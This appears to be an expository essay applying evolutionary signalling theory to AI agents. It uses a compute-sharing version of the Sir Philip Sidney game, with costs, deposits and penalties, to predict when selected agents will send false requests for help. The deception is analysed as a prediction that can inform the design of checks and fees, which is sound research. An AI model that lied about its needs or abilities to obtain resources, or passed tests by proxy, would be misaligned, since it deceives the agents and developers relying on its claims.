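# When signalling theory predicts that evolving AI agents will deceive

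## Signals, deception and a model of one agent asking another for help

Signalling theory is the branch of evolutionary biology that studies how organisms come to inform or mislead one another. Biologists developed it mainly to explain animal signals, such as a chick's begging for food, the bright skin that warns that a frog is poisonous, and the peacock's tail. Economists and philosophers have built closely related models. The mathematics applies to any population whose members communicate and then multiply or disappear according to how well they do, and this can include a population of AI agents.

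An animal often needs to know something about another that it cannot see, such as its health or strength. *Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, points out that the watcher should heed a display only if it gains on average by doing so, while the displaying animal will be informative only if that serves its own interest. *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, by Huttegger and Zollman, explains why courtship signals should therefore stop being informative. High-quality males evolve a conspicuous trait, but low-quality males evolve it too because it wins them mates. Once both look the same, selection favours females that ignore the trait, and it no longer benefits its bearers. Yet many animal signals do carry information. Signalling theory has to explain why any signal stays believable if false ones benefit the signaller, and when agents selected for success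 would come to lie.

### Signals, cues and selection

In biology, a signal is an act or trait that evolved because it changes another individual's behaviour in a way that benefits the individual producing it, such as a bird's call that makes a stalking cat give up the hunt. The producer is the sender, and the individual that observes the signal and responds is the receiver. A cue also gives information but did not evolve to do so, such as the rustle of leaves as a bird feeds. A program's slowness could be a cue if other programs learn that late answers indicate heavy load, even though the delay was not selected for that purpose. If slow programs then start to receive help because they are slow, selection can act on the delay itself, which turns the cue into a signal.

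The anglerfish's lure is a borderline case under this definition. It evolved because of its effect on prey, but Chisausky and colleagues distinguish it from signalling proper because the prey did not evolve to respond to lures. The prey are looking for food, and lures are so rare compared with real food that prey have not evolved to avoid them. AI agents may meet similar receivers, such as a fixed program that grants any well-formed request. Most of the theory concerns receivers that are themselves under selection and can evolve to ignore signals that harm them.

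Sender and receiver have a conflict of interest when some senders gain from a response that harms the receiver. When a predator avoids a poisonous frog, both animals benefit. A harmless frog with the same colours also benefits if the predator avoids it, but the predator is worse off. Gains and losses here are in fitness, which is roughly an individual's expected number of surviving descendants.

Here, an evolving AI agent is a program whose behaviour depends on instructions that its copies inherit, such as the weights of a neural network, a written prompt or a piece of code. Copies vary, a scoring procedure tests each variant on some task, and only the high scorers are copied for the next round. An agent's fitness is the expected number of copies made of it. The agent does not need to copy itself or want to persist. A developer who keeps the best of twenty prompts every week is running a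 selection process, perhaps without thinking of it as one.

What such a process selects among are strategies, complete rules of behaviour: for a sender, what to send in each state of the world, and for a receiver, what to do on each signal. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it by selection. Huttegger and Zollman give the standard formal version. Write u(x, y) for the fitness of an individual that plays x against one that plays y. Then s is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every alternative t,

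- u(s, s) > u(t, s), or
- u(s, s) = u(t, s) and u(s, t) > u(t, t).

The first line covers a mutant that does worse against residents than residents do. The second covers a mutant that does equally well against residents but fails to spread because residents do better than mutants against the occasional mutant. Senders and receivers have different options, so theorists apply the definition by letting every individual take both roles, with a rule for each. The stable strategies are then exactly the pairs of rules where either side would do strictly worse by changing its rule alone.

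### Deception without intention

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, offer a definition of deception that doesn't require intention. The ordinary idea of lying, which assumes a liar who knows the truth and means to hide it, is little use for a begging chick and fits awkwardly on a program whose behaviour came from a scoring procedure. They first have to establish what a signal means, because otherwise no use of it could be false.

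The philosopher Brian Skyrms had proposed a statistical answer, that a signal's content is the change it makes to the probabilities of the possible states of the world. The courtship game that Shea and colleagues analyse shows a limit of this account. A female gets 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality one and 1 from declining. Either kind of male gets 2 if she accepts and 1 if she declines, minus the cost of any display. In one stable state of the game, so many low-quality males display that a displaying male is equally likely to be of low or high quality. On the statistical account, the display then means that the odds are even, which is accurate whoever sends it, so no displaying male is lying.

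They instead ask why the practice of sending and responding persists. Their baseline is the average payoff each party would get if the receiver ignored all signals and chose its best single response. In some states, the response to the signal brings both parties more than their baseline. Those states keep the practice going, and they make up what the paper calls the signal's functional content. In the courtship game, the baseline is 1 for each party, and only mating with a high-quality male gives both more than that. So the display means "high quality", although half the displays come from males that lack it. Likewise, the vervet monkey's snake alarm means "snake" because running for the trees helps when there is a snake, however many of the alarms are false.

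On this account, a sender deceives a receiver when it sends a signal with false content and the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. For example, a low-quality male who signals to a female that he is high-quality has only attempted deception if she turns him down.

This is a fairly narrow notion. Skyrms counts a sender as deceptive if it uses one signal for two states, so that the receiver settles for a compromise response that suits the sender. Shea and colleagues disagree, arguing that the sender has only withheld information, because the signal is true in both states and the receiver still does better than it would with no signal. Chisausky and colleagues make a similar distinction for signals that vary in strength. They count signals as honest even if all senders exaggerate, as long as receivers can still infer each sender's true quality from the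 strength of its signal. A sender is deceptive when it exaggerates beyond that and the receiver misjudges its quality.

The definition is too strict for evolving agents in one respect. Functional content exists only at an equilibrium that selection maintains, so by this definition a population still in flux contains no deception. But the period of interest may be when liars are spreading. The looser term "false signal" avoids this problem. It means a signal that benefits the sender and is sent in a state other than the one receivers have come to associate with it.

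The larger gap concerns language. Shea and colleagues do not claim to capture the meaning found in human language and thought, and suggest that functional content may be a simpler relative or a precursor of it. An agent built on a language model, a system trained to produce text, can write "my allocation has run out", a sentence whose meaning English speakers settled long before the agent met any receiver. The sentence can be false on its first use, with no history of selection behind it. Such an agent may also write out a plan to mislead before it acts, and a reader of the plan learns something that the outcome alone would not show. The functional definition puts a planned lie in the same class as a habit of overstating need that arose through selection, whenever their effects match. That seems right for predicting which behaviour will spread, since selection acts on effects. It is less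 useful for predicting what the agent will do in a situation that selection never covered, where the plan may matter a good deal.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game, with compute for water

The standard small model of signalling under conflict is the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after a sixteenth-century English poet and soldier. Sidney lay wounded after fighting the Spanish at Zutphen and, so the story goes, gave his water to another wounded man with the words "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine". The British biologist John Maynard Smith turned the scene into a game in 1991. In a 1997 recording, Web of Stories' *My explanation of the Sir Philip Sidney game*, he makes the soldier Sidney's brother, which gives Sidney a Darwinian reason to give up the water. Maynard Smith wanted to know whether the soldier could have a signal that he would send only if he was really dying.

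In this version of the game, compute, the processor time that AI agents run on, replaces the water. One agent, the asker, has a job to finish and knows whether it is short of compute. A second agent, the holder, has a block of compute but cannot see whether the asker is short. The asker may send a request, which leaves it worse off whether or not the request is true and whether or not help arrives, for example by taking time from the job. The holder then either keeps its block or hands it over whole. The structure and letters follow the game in Bergstrom and Lachmann's *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, except that p here stands for the base rate of need. The values are illustrative.

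| Quantity | Letter | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to an asker in need that gets no help | a | 0.9 |
| Loss to an asker not in need that gets no help | b | 0.5 |
| Cost to the holder of giving | d | 0.35 |
| Relatedness | k | 0.5 |
| Base rate of need | p | 0.3 |
| Signal cost | c | varies |

Relatedness, k, is the weight a strategy gives to the other agent's payoff because the two share heritable instructions. If askers and holders are often copies of a common ancestor, instructions that lead a holder to give will often benefit copies of themselves in the asker, so selection can favour the gift. Biologists therefore add k times the partner's payoff to an individual's own payoff and call the sum inclusive fitness. Bergstrom and Lachmann point out that the two players need not be kin so long as they have a common interest, as a mated pair does. The same algebra would apply to two unrelated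 agents that earn part of their score on a joint project. Bergstrom and Lachmann also acknowledge that the method is limited because it holds k constant, assumes that fitness effects add up, and can test only whether a nearly uniform population resists small changes.

An agent that has the compute it needs gets a payoff of 1. The possible results of a meeting, before any signal cost, are as follows.

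| Asker's state | Holder's act | Asker's own payoff | Holder's own payoff | Asker's inclusive fitness | Holder's inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In need | gives | 1 | 0.65 | 1.325 | 1.15 |
| In need | keeps | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.05 |
| Not in need | gives | 1 | 0.65 | 1.325 | 1.15 |
| Not in need | keeps | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.25 |

The holder loses 0.35 by giving. If the asker is in need, the gift is worth 0.9 to the asker and therefore 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to the holder, who gains 0.10 overall. If the asker is not in need, the gift is worth 0.5 to the asker and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the holder, who loses 0.10 overall. The holder therefore does best by giving only when the asker is in need.

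The asker, however, benefits from the gift whether or not it is in need. Half of the holder's cost, 0.175, counts against the asker too, but an asker in need still gains 0.9 − 0.175 = 0.725, and one that is not in need gains 0.5 − 0.175 = 0.325, which gives it a reason to lie. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, state the general condition for such a conflict as b > kd, which holds here because 0.5 > 0.175.

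A holder with no information about the asker must rely on the base rate of need. The gift is then worth 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.31 to the holder on average, less than the 0.35 it would lose by giving, so it keeps the compute. A request can change this only if at least half of those who send it are in need, because at one-half the value of the gift reaches exactly 0.35. If all requests were true, the holder would gain 0.03 per meeting on average compared with never giving, and the asker would gain about 0.22, both before subtracting signal costs. If everyone asked and the holder always gave, the holder would lose 0.04 per meeting on average.

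These numbers also create a problem for the functional definition of content. A holder that never gives has an average inclusive fitness of 1.19, but one that gives to an asker in need gets at most 1.15. Under the definition as written, the request would therefore mean nothing and nobody could lie with it. This happens because a partner in need lowers the holder's inclusive fitness whatever the holder does. Shea and colleagues saw that the Sidney game causes trouble for their average baseline and suggested a more local one, but they did not work it out. One way to do so is to take a request already sent, with any fitness loss from sending it already incurred, and compare what each agent gets if the holder gives with what it gets if the holder refuses. Both agents do better with giving if the asker is in need, but only the asker does if it is not. On that reading, a request that holders act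 on means "in need", and an asker that sends it without need and receives the compute has deceived the holder, leaving the holder 0.10 worse off.

### Three possible outcomes, and how a population reaches one

Askers and holders can settle into one of three equilibria. In the honest equilibrium, askers request compute only when they need it, and holders give only on request. In a pooling equilibrium, all askers behave alike, so their behaviour carries no information. With the numbers above, this means that no asker makes a request and holders keep their compute. In a hybrid equilibrium, every asker in need makes a request, some of the others do too, and holders grant only some requests. The share of askers who lie and the share of requests granted keep each other stable. If the cost of a request, c, is above 0.325, it wipes out the gain from lying, which is the idea behind the best-known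 explanation of honesty. The hybrid equilibrium becomes possible when c is too low to do this.

A population may never reach an equilibrium, even a stable one. Huttegger and Zollman show this with a game in which sender and receiver have no conflict of interest. With two equally likely states of the world, practically every starting population evolves perfect signalling. If one state is nine times as likely as the other, that outcome is far from guaranteed, because a receiver that always acts on the likelier state is already right 90 per cent of the time. With three equally likely states, about 5 per cent of starting populations end in only partial communication. The set of starting populations that lead to a given equilibrium is its basin of attraction, and finding it requires a model of how populations change.

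The usual choice is the replicator dynamics, a set of equations in which a strategy's share of the population grows when the strategy does better than the average and shrinks when it does worse. For senders and receivers in separate populations, Kane and Zollman write the rate of change of the share xᵢ of sender strategy i as

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [π(i, y) − π(x, y)]

where π(i, y) is the payoff of strategy i against the current mix y of receivers and π(x, y) is the average payoff among senders. A matching equation governs the receivers.

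Suppose that, in the compute game, making a request lowers the asker's payoff by 0.1, holders grant every request, and 1 per cent of askers ask regardless of need while the rest ask only when in need. The liars have an advantage of 0.7 × (0.325 − 0.1) = 0.1575, because seven times in ten they get compute that an honest asker would not request. If the holders never change, the liars reach half the population after about 29 units of time, where each unit is a generation if the payoffs are growth rates per generation. As lying spreads, the holders' average gain from granting requests shrinks, and it becomes a loss once lying is common enough. If the holders were also evolving, they would start to refuse requests, and the liars would lose their advantage.

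The equations assume a very large population that pairs off at random, and they add no strategies to those present at the start. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) use reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to increase their reward, because such agents are not limited to the initial strategies. Pairs of these agents played the Sidney game for 500 rounds, with 1,000 repetitions for each of three sets of payoffs. The asker most often learned to send no signal, doing so in 83, 46 and 82 per cent of runs respectively. The holder most often learned to keep the resource every time under the first set of payoffs and to give it every time under the other two. They conclude that the game offers no incentive for honest signalling.

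That seems too strong. In the reported runs, the asker was either always in need or never in need, so a request could not convey any information about need. Varying the need would have made little difference. In the first setting, the holder lost 0.8 by giving and gained at most 0.5, even when the asker was in need. In the other two, the holder did better by giving even when the asker had no need. In the compute game, the holder gains 0.45 by giving to an asker in need and 0.25 by giving to one that is not, and what it loses by giving lies between those values, so it has a reason to heed requests that the holders in those runs lacked.

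## The view that signals stay honest because they are costly

In the compute game, an asker that is not in need gains 0.325 by lying to a holder that believes it. The Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that costs protect signals against such lies. His best-known example was the peacock's train. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) recounts that Darwin had thought such ornaments evolve even though they reduce survival. Zahavi thought they evolve because of this cost. On his account, a peahen can trust a long train because only a male in good condition can survive with one. He called this the handicap principle and later applied it to all communication.

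The idea is attractive because it lets an animal that meets a stranger once believe the stranger's signal without checking it, remembering it or having any way to punish a lie. It can also explain why some displays are so large, since a small bright patch would be as easy to recognise as a metre of feathers and would take much less energy to grow. The idea applies to signals between enemies too. Some gazelles stot, or leap high into the air, when a predator is near, which looks like a waste of energy they will need for running. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) cites field observations from 1988 in which wild dogs were more likely to chase the gazelles that stotted less. When the dogs did give chase, the gazelles that had stotted more intensively were more likely to escape. So stotting carried information, and the dogs acted on it. The observations don't show why weak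 gazelles do not leap just as high. Perhaps they could but would lose too much by it, as Zahavi would expect, or perhaps they can't.

The economist Michael Spence had worked out the arithmetic of a similar idea for job applicants in 1973. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be. In Spence's example, some applicants produce 1 and others produce 2, and an amount of education y costs the first group y but the second only y/2. Suppose that employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. If y* is above 1, a less productive applicant who meets the standard ends up with 2 − y*, which is less than the 1 they would get without any education. If y* is below 2, a more productive applicant who meets it ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1. Any standard between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants correctly, even if education teaches them nothing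 useful.

Spence's model gave exact conditions under which costs keep signals honest, and it made the employer's response part of the explanation. It also showed that honest signalling can leave all applicants worse off. With an education standard of 1.5, the more productive applicants end up with 1.25 and the others with 1. If the two groups are equally large and employers ignore education, every applicant gets the average wage of 1.5.

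### Waste and unequal costs

Biologists were sceptical of Zahavi until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model in which males choose how strongly to signal and females choose how to respond. Grafen assumed that the strength of a male's signal depends on his condition, and that a given signal reduces survival more for a male in poor condition than for one in good condition. Another centimetre of tail is then a bigger risk for a weak male, so he does best to grow a shorter one, and females can judge his condition from its length. The model extended Zahavi's argument to signals that vary by degree, in a population where males and females both evolve. Grafen took the result as confirmation of Zahavi, including the claim that honest signals have to be wasteful, and many biologists agreed.

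The two claims differ, however. Zahavi wrote that "the waste itself" makes a display reliable. In the courtship game described earlier, strong and weak males alike gain 1 if the female accepts them. If displaying costs every male 0.6, they all benefit from it, and if it costs every male 1.2, none do. A uniform cost therefore can't separate strong males from weak ones, however high it is. If displaying costs a strong male 0.6 and a weak male 1.2, only the strong ones display. Grafen's signals are honest because he assumes unequal costs like these.

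Zahavi can be read more charitably as saying that an equal loss hurts a poor individual more, as a $100 fine does. This reading makes his claim the same as Grafen's, but it also makes the amount that honest senders lose a side effect. Számadó and colleagues, who have long opposed the handicap principle, go further and argue that honest senders need not lose anything.

The animal evidence for this view is weaker than its fame suggests. Much of the research that Zahavi inspired measured the energy or other bodily resources that displays use up. Számadó and colleagues object that using these resources may raise an animal's fitness, lower it or do neither. They list the peacock's train, the bowerbird's bower and the begging of chicks among the signals for which studies failed to find what the theory predicts. Kane and Zollman describe more mixed results, with some studies finding high signal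 costs and others finding no significant cost. Even a high cost would not show that cost keeps a signal honest, because a costly signal can be honest for another reason.

### The price of a request

The compute game departs from Grafen's model in that a request costs every asker the same amount, c. A uniform charge can still keep requests honest. Suppose that holders give to every asker that sends a request and to no others. Help brings an asker in need a net gain of 0.725, so it does better to ask as long as c is below that. An asker that is not in need would gain only 0.325, so it does better to stay silent as long as c is above that. In letters, the honesty condition is

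b − kd < c < a − kd

or, with the values of the compute game, 0.325 < c < 0.725.

Asking costs both kinds of asker the same amount, but the one in need gains more from it. Similarly, a $50 taxi fare puts off most people who could easily walk, but not someone about to miss a flight. If asking costs 0.4, an asker in need comes out 0.325 ahead and a liar loses 0.075. If it costs 0.8, nobody asks, even those in need.

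The range of charges that keep askers honest is 0.4 wide. This width is a − b, the difference between what the compute is worth to an asker in need and what it is worth to one that is not. If it were worth the same to both, no uniform charge could separate them. Wojtowicz and DeDeo distinguish two general routes to honesty. Senders may get the same benefit at different costs, as Spence's applicants do, or bear the same cost for different benefits, as the askers do. Models of begging chicks usually take the second form, because a given amount of food is worth more to a hungrier chick.

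A signal cost in the honest range can still leave the holder worse off than if nobody ever asked. Before signal costs, honest requests bring the holder an average gain of 0.03 per meeting. But three askers in ten incur the cost c, and half of that counts against the holder through relatedness, for an average loss of 0.15c per meeting. At the lowest honest cost this loss is about 0.049, so the holder ends up about 0.019 worse off. The holder would benefit only if c were below 0.2, and askers lie when it is that low. Once a request arrives, the holder still does best to grant it, because the asker has already incurred the cost. A cost in the honest range also doesn't guarantee that a population will become honest, since costly honesty seldom evolved in Kane and Zollman's simulations even where it was stable.

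The kind of cost also matters. The game assumes that a request costs every asker the same, but if sending one takes processor time, it may cost more to an asker that is short of processor time. Suppose that a request costs 0.75 to an asker in need and 0.2 to one with time to spare. On balance, the first would lose 0.025 by asking and the second would gain 0.125, so only liars would ask. Grafen's condition, that a signal costs weaker senders more, supports honesty when the signal advertises strength but undermines it when the signal is a request for help.

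### An experiment with blue jays

*Why not lie?* (Polnaszek and Stephens, 2014) reports an experiment that directly varied the cost of a signal. *Why does costly signalling evolve?* (Számadó and Penn, 2015), a critique, describes the design. The experimenters trained pairs of blue jays in adjacent cages, one as sender and one as receiver. In each trial, red lights that only the sender could see showed whether the state was "true" or "false". The sender hopped onto one of two perches, one of which was the signal for "true", and the receiver then chose a perch of its own. The receiver earned food if its choice matched the state.

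In one treatment, the sender also earned food when the receiver was right. In the other, the sender did better if the receiver acted as though the state was "true", whatever the lights showed. The experimenters made the signal costly by requiring the sender to fly back and forth to a third perch before it could use the signalling perch.

In the experiment, a sender gained 1 when the receiver believed the signal and the state was "true", and a smaller positive amount when the receiver believed it and the state was "false". Honesty should therefore be the sender's best policy when the signal cost lies between those two gains. The same condition applies in the compute game when relatedness is zero, where c has to lie between 0.5 and 0.9.

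The jays behaved largely as predicted. When sender and receiver had the same interests, senders were consistently honest whatever the cost. When their interests conflicted, senders often deceived when the cost was low, but much less when it was high. Receivers also followed the signal more often when it was reliable.

Számadó and Penn praise the experiment but deny that it supports Zahavi. The receivers could not see the flights, so they cannot have been impressed by waste. The experiment also did not test Grafen's condition, because the flights were the same in both states and only the benefits differed. They also point out that the experimenters imposed the cost, which leaves open how a costly signal would evolve, and that the experiment studied birds learning to earn food pellets rather than a population under selection.

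The first two objections seem right. The experiment supports the narrower claim that placing the same burden on every signal discourages lying when the burden is large enough and true signals bring the sender more than false ones. The other two objections matter less for AI agents. A platform can impose a fee on its agents as directly as the experimenters imposed flights, and developers often do train agents through rewards.

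### What could be costly for a language-model agent

The most obvious cost of a signal is the fee for text. Companies that run language models commonly charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of one, so a false claim costs as much as a true one of the same length. The compute game shows that requests for help can still be honest when this is so, but the fee is too small to keep them honest. Suppose that a finished job is worth $10, which corresponds to a payoff of 1, and that a million tokens also cost $10. A request of 100 tokens then costs a tenth of a cent, while the lowest price that keeps requests honest is $3.25. The asker would have to write 325,000 tokens to reach that price, and the holder would have its own costs if it read them all.

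The fee may not count as a signal cost, because a signal cost has to reduce an agent's fitness. If a developer pays the bill and keeps whichever agents finish the most jobs, spending more on tokens doesn't reduce the number of copies made of an agent. The fee affects selection only if the developer subtracts it from the agent's score, or if it uses up a budget that the agent needs for its job.

Effort has similar problems. Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the term "mental proof" for an observable action that certifies something unobservable about a person's mind. A careful apology is one example, because the thought it takes suggests that the person apologising values the relationship. Language models now let anyone produce such an apology with a short instruction. In an experiment they cite, people found an apology less sincere, and were less likely to forgive, if the writer had relied heavily on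 AI, but not if the writer had used it only to correct spelling or grammar.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that the damage depends on how AI changes the costs. If it lets everyone perform an action as easily as the most able people could before, the action no longer distinguishes anyone, but if it halves everyone's costs, those costs still differ. In Spence's example, employers could then double the standard. A holder could likewise ask for twice as much text if writing took half the effort. Once writing takes almost no effort, however, no practical length is enough, and a long, thoughtful account of why an agent needs compute is hardly better evidence than one line.

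When an agent claims an ability, a test may work better than a uniform fee. If a contract is worth the same to a capable agent and an incapable one, a uniform fee cannot separate them, but a test can cost them different amounts. Suppose the contract is worth 0.5 to any agent and each attempt at the test costs 0.1. An agent that passes nine times in ten pays about 0.11 on average for a pass, and one that passes once in ten pays 1. Only the first gains by taking the test. If an incapable agent cannot pass at all, the test becomes what biologists call an index. *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty* (Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, 2014) contrasts signals that are too costly to fake with index signals, which a sender without the relevant quality cannot produce.

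This resembles Wojtowicz and DeDeo's second form of mental proof, the proof of knowledge, which comes from cryptography. One party convinces another that it has some knowledge by doing something that would be very hard without it. In a sound procedure, a sincere party always succeeds and an impostor has only a tiny chance of success. Generative AI weakens such proofs too, because people can use it to pass without the ability they are supposed to demonstrate. An agent could do the same by handing the test to a stronger model, although this would mislead the receiver only if the agent could not also use that model on the job.

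Tests are much less useful for showing need, because an agent with plenty of compute can easily fail a test, or finish it late, to look short of compute. A deposit is more promising. If it is never returned, it is an ordinary signal cost and has to lie between 0.325 and 0.725. Alternatively, the asker could get it back unless a later check shows that it was not in need. If checks catch half of all liars and a liar keeps the compute either way, any deposit above 0.65 removes the gain from lying, while an honest asker loses only the use of the deposit for a time. The deposit has to be something that an asker in need can spare, which rules out compute.

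### When false requests should spread

The costly-signalling view predicts that false signals will spread when the signal cost is less than what a liar gains from being believed. In the compute game, that gain is b − kd. If holders grant every request, liars should decline when the signal cost is above 0.325 and increase when it is below. Near this threshold, the change may be too slow to notice easily. In the earlier example, with a signal cost of 0.1, liars took about 29 generations to reach half the population. With a cost of 0.3, they would need about 263, and after 100 generations they would still be only about 5.5 per cent of askers. An experimenter who stopped at that point could easily conclude, wrongly, that the cost was keeping signals honest.

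The threshold also rises with the stakes. If the asker's possible losses and the holder's loss from giving all doubled, a liar would gain 0.65, so a fee of 0.4 that had kept small requests honest would no longer deter lying.

A simulation of bacteria in *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* gives the prediction some support. Many bacteria release a signalling molecule and cooperate once enough of it builds up around them. In the simulation, mutation could freely produce liars, which released the signal without cooperating. As the view predicts, liars appeared only when signalling and responding both cost very little. Even then, they were extremely rare. But the cooperators' baseline signal cost them nothing and other bacteria still responded to it, whereas liars bore a cost to produce the same signal.

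## The view that honesty depends on the cost of lying

A charge on every request deters liars but also burdens honest askers. According to a rival view, signals can stay honest without any charge on honest senders, as long as anyone who lied would lose more by it than they would gain from being believed.

Hurd (1995), in *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games*, made the case with about the simplest signalling game possible. A sender of high or low quality chooses between two displays, and a receiver then accepts or rejects it. Acceptance is worth V to either kind of sender. Write H for what the more impressive display costs a high-quality sender, over and above the plainer one, and L for what it costs a low-quality sender. Only high-quality senders gain by using it if

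H < V < L

In the courtship game, V is 1. If the display costs strong males nothing and weak males 1.2, only strong males display. If it costs strong males 0.6 and weak males 0.8, weak males display too, even though the cost to strong males is higher. Hurd called L the stabilising cost to distinguish it from the handicap, H. No weak male displays in an honest population, so a biologist who measures only the displays that occur will never observe L, the cost that keeps the signal honest.

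H can even be negative. Hurd imagined a bird that catches insects in flight. A long tail helps a high-quality male to fly, while a low-quality male does better to spend the same resources on its immune system, so females could judge males by their tails. Hurd conceded that such a tail might be better described as a cue, since a high-quality male would benefit from growing it even if no female looked.

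### Signals that vary in strength

Hurd doubted that free honest signals would be found where quality and signals vary by degree. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that such signals are possible in that case too. In their simplest example, a sender can claim any quality up to its true one for free but dies if it claims more. Every sender then claims its true quality, and does so for free.

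The cost need not be so drastic. To keep a signaller honest, claiming slightly more than the truth must add at least as much cost as it gains. The cost of the honest signal itself is the sum of all the small increases in cost up to that level. If the cost stays nearly flat until just short of the truth and then rises steeply, that sum is tiny. Lachmann and colleagues applied this to Godfray's 1991 model of begging chicks, which had seemed to show that honest begging must be costly. In that model, a chick given the amount of food that is best for its parent would still gain from more, at a rate of 0.04 per unit. They constructed a cost that rises at this rate at the honest signal, and honest chicks bore a cost of less than 0.001.

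The steep rise in cost must come at a different point for each sender, so the cost has to depend on the truth. But Lachmann and colleagues accept that it often won't. If the cost of begging comes from predators hearing it, a hungry chick and a full one run the same risk, and honest begging will have a high cost. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, likewise found that the older models' prediction of a particular cost of begging holds only if that cost doesn't depend on the chick's condition.

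Other animals can make a signal more costly when it is false. Male sparrows have black bibs that indicate how well they fight. A large bib costs very little to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs are too large for their fighting ability. Chisausky and colleagues describe a similar case in paper wasps, where weak fighters with the facial markings of strong ones suffer more aggression. A sparrow can test a rival by approaching it or starting a fight, whereas a peahen cannot check a male's genetic quality before she mates. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect cheap signals where interests coincide or where receivers can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere.

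### Why the honest sender's cost can take any value

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, turned these examples into a general result. Suppose that an asker can request any amount of a resource, z, and that the holder gives what it is asked for. The asker's fitness is

w(z) = B(z) + T(z)

where B is the benefit of receiving z. T, the trade-off function, is everything else that asking for z adds to the asker's fitness or takes away from it. Write ẑ for the amount that the holder would choose to give if it could see the asker's true condition. The asker will request exactly ẑ if its own fitness peaks there, which requires

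- w′(ẑ) = 0, so that T′(ẑ) = −B′(ẑ), and
- w″(ẑ) < 0, so that T″(ẑ) < −B″(ẑ).

The first condition means that, at the honest request, a little more of the resource brings no net gain. The second ensures that this point is a peak and not a trough. Any smooth trade-off function that meets both can be written as

T(z) = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

where ε is any positive number and the conditions leave the later terms open. D is the value of T at the honest request, and so it is what honesty itself costs or earns. Neither condition restricts D, because adding a constant raises or lowers the whole fitness curve without moving its peak. D can be negative, which is a cost, or zero, or positive, which is a benefit.

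Suppose one asker is moderately short of compute and another is severely short. The first values z units at 10z − z²/2 and the second at 14z − z²/2, and the holder would give them 4 and 8 units if it knew their needs. At those amounts, both askers still value extra compute at 6 per unit, so asking for more has to cost them 6 per unit. A platform could charge 6 for every unit requested, or it could make requests free and fine askers 6 for each unit beyond what the holder would have given had it known the truth.

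| Asker and request | Net gain with the price | Net gain with the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately short, asks for 4 (honest) | 32 − 24 = 8 | 32 |
| Moderately short, asks for 8 (false) | 48 − 48 = 0 | 48 − 24 = 24 |
| Severely short, asks for 8 (honest) | 80 − 48 = 32 | 80 |

The lie leaves the moderately short asker 8 worse off under either scheme, so both deter it equally. But honest askers lose 24 or 48 to the price and nothing to the fine. The price's advantage is that the platform can charge it without knowing anything about the asker, whereas to impose the fine it must find out whether the asker lied.

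The fine has a sharp corner at the honest request, which the formula does not allow. A smooth T that is zero at the honest request must be slightly positive just below it, which rewards askers slightly for understating their need. This odd reward makes exactly free signals less natural than the algebra suggests, although Lachmann and colleagues' nearly free signals don't need it.

Earlier models gave positive costs because they were built on the assumptions that stronger signals always cost more and that the lowest-quality senders send no signal and bear no cost. The price in the example fits both assumptions. Számadó and colleagues also analyse models in which costs and benefits multiply, as when a male's mating success counts only if he survives. In these models D also appears in the other terms, but honest signals can still cost nothing or even benefit the sender.

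The paper acknowledges that its result describes fitness close to an honest equilibrium and cannot show that a population will reach that equilibrium or that no dishonest equilibrium exists. The result also does not determine which signal goes with which condition, so without further assumptions two senders of different quality might use the same signal.

### Penalties in the compute game

In the compute game, let requests be free, so that c = 0, and let holders grant all of them. An asker that is not in need gains b − kd = 0.325 by lying. Suppose that a check catches a liar with probability m and that the liar then loses f in fitness but keeps the compute. Lying fails when

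m × f > 0.325

The penalty must be only about 0.36 if a check catches nine liars in ten, 0.65 if it catches half, as with the refundable deposit described earlier, and 3.25 if it catches a tenth. These figures treat m as fixed from outside, as if the platform ran the checks. If holders choose whether to check, they may not find it worthwhile when nearly everyone is honest.

Penalties can leave the holder better off than if nobody ever asked, whereas even the lowest signal cost that kept requests honest left it worse off. When requests are honest and free, the holder keeps the full gain of 0.03 per meeting, provided that someone else bears the cost of the checks.

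The amount a penalty can take away is limited. A liar that gets the compute has a payoff of 1, and if its fitness depends only on that meeting, it can lose at most 1. The check then has to catch more than 32.5 per cent of liars to deter lying. An agent that expects a payoff of 1 in each of another twenty meetings can lose 20 if the developer deletes it, so catching just over 1.6 per cent is enough. Like a fee, a penalty deters lying only if it affects which agents the developer copies.

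Honesty becomes costly again if the check makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly condemns one honest asker in twenty. If it catches half of all liars and the penalty is 0.8, an honest request costs 0.04 on average. If it catches only a tenth of them and the penalty is 4, liars face the same expected loss of 0.4, but an honest request now costs 0.2 on average, which cancels the holder's gain. Lachmann and colleagues similarly argue that when sparrows misread each other's bibs, honest birds get into costly fights, so selection favours clear signals.

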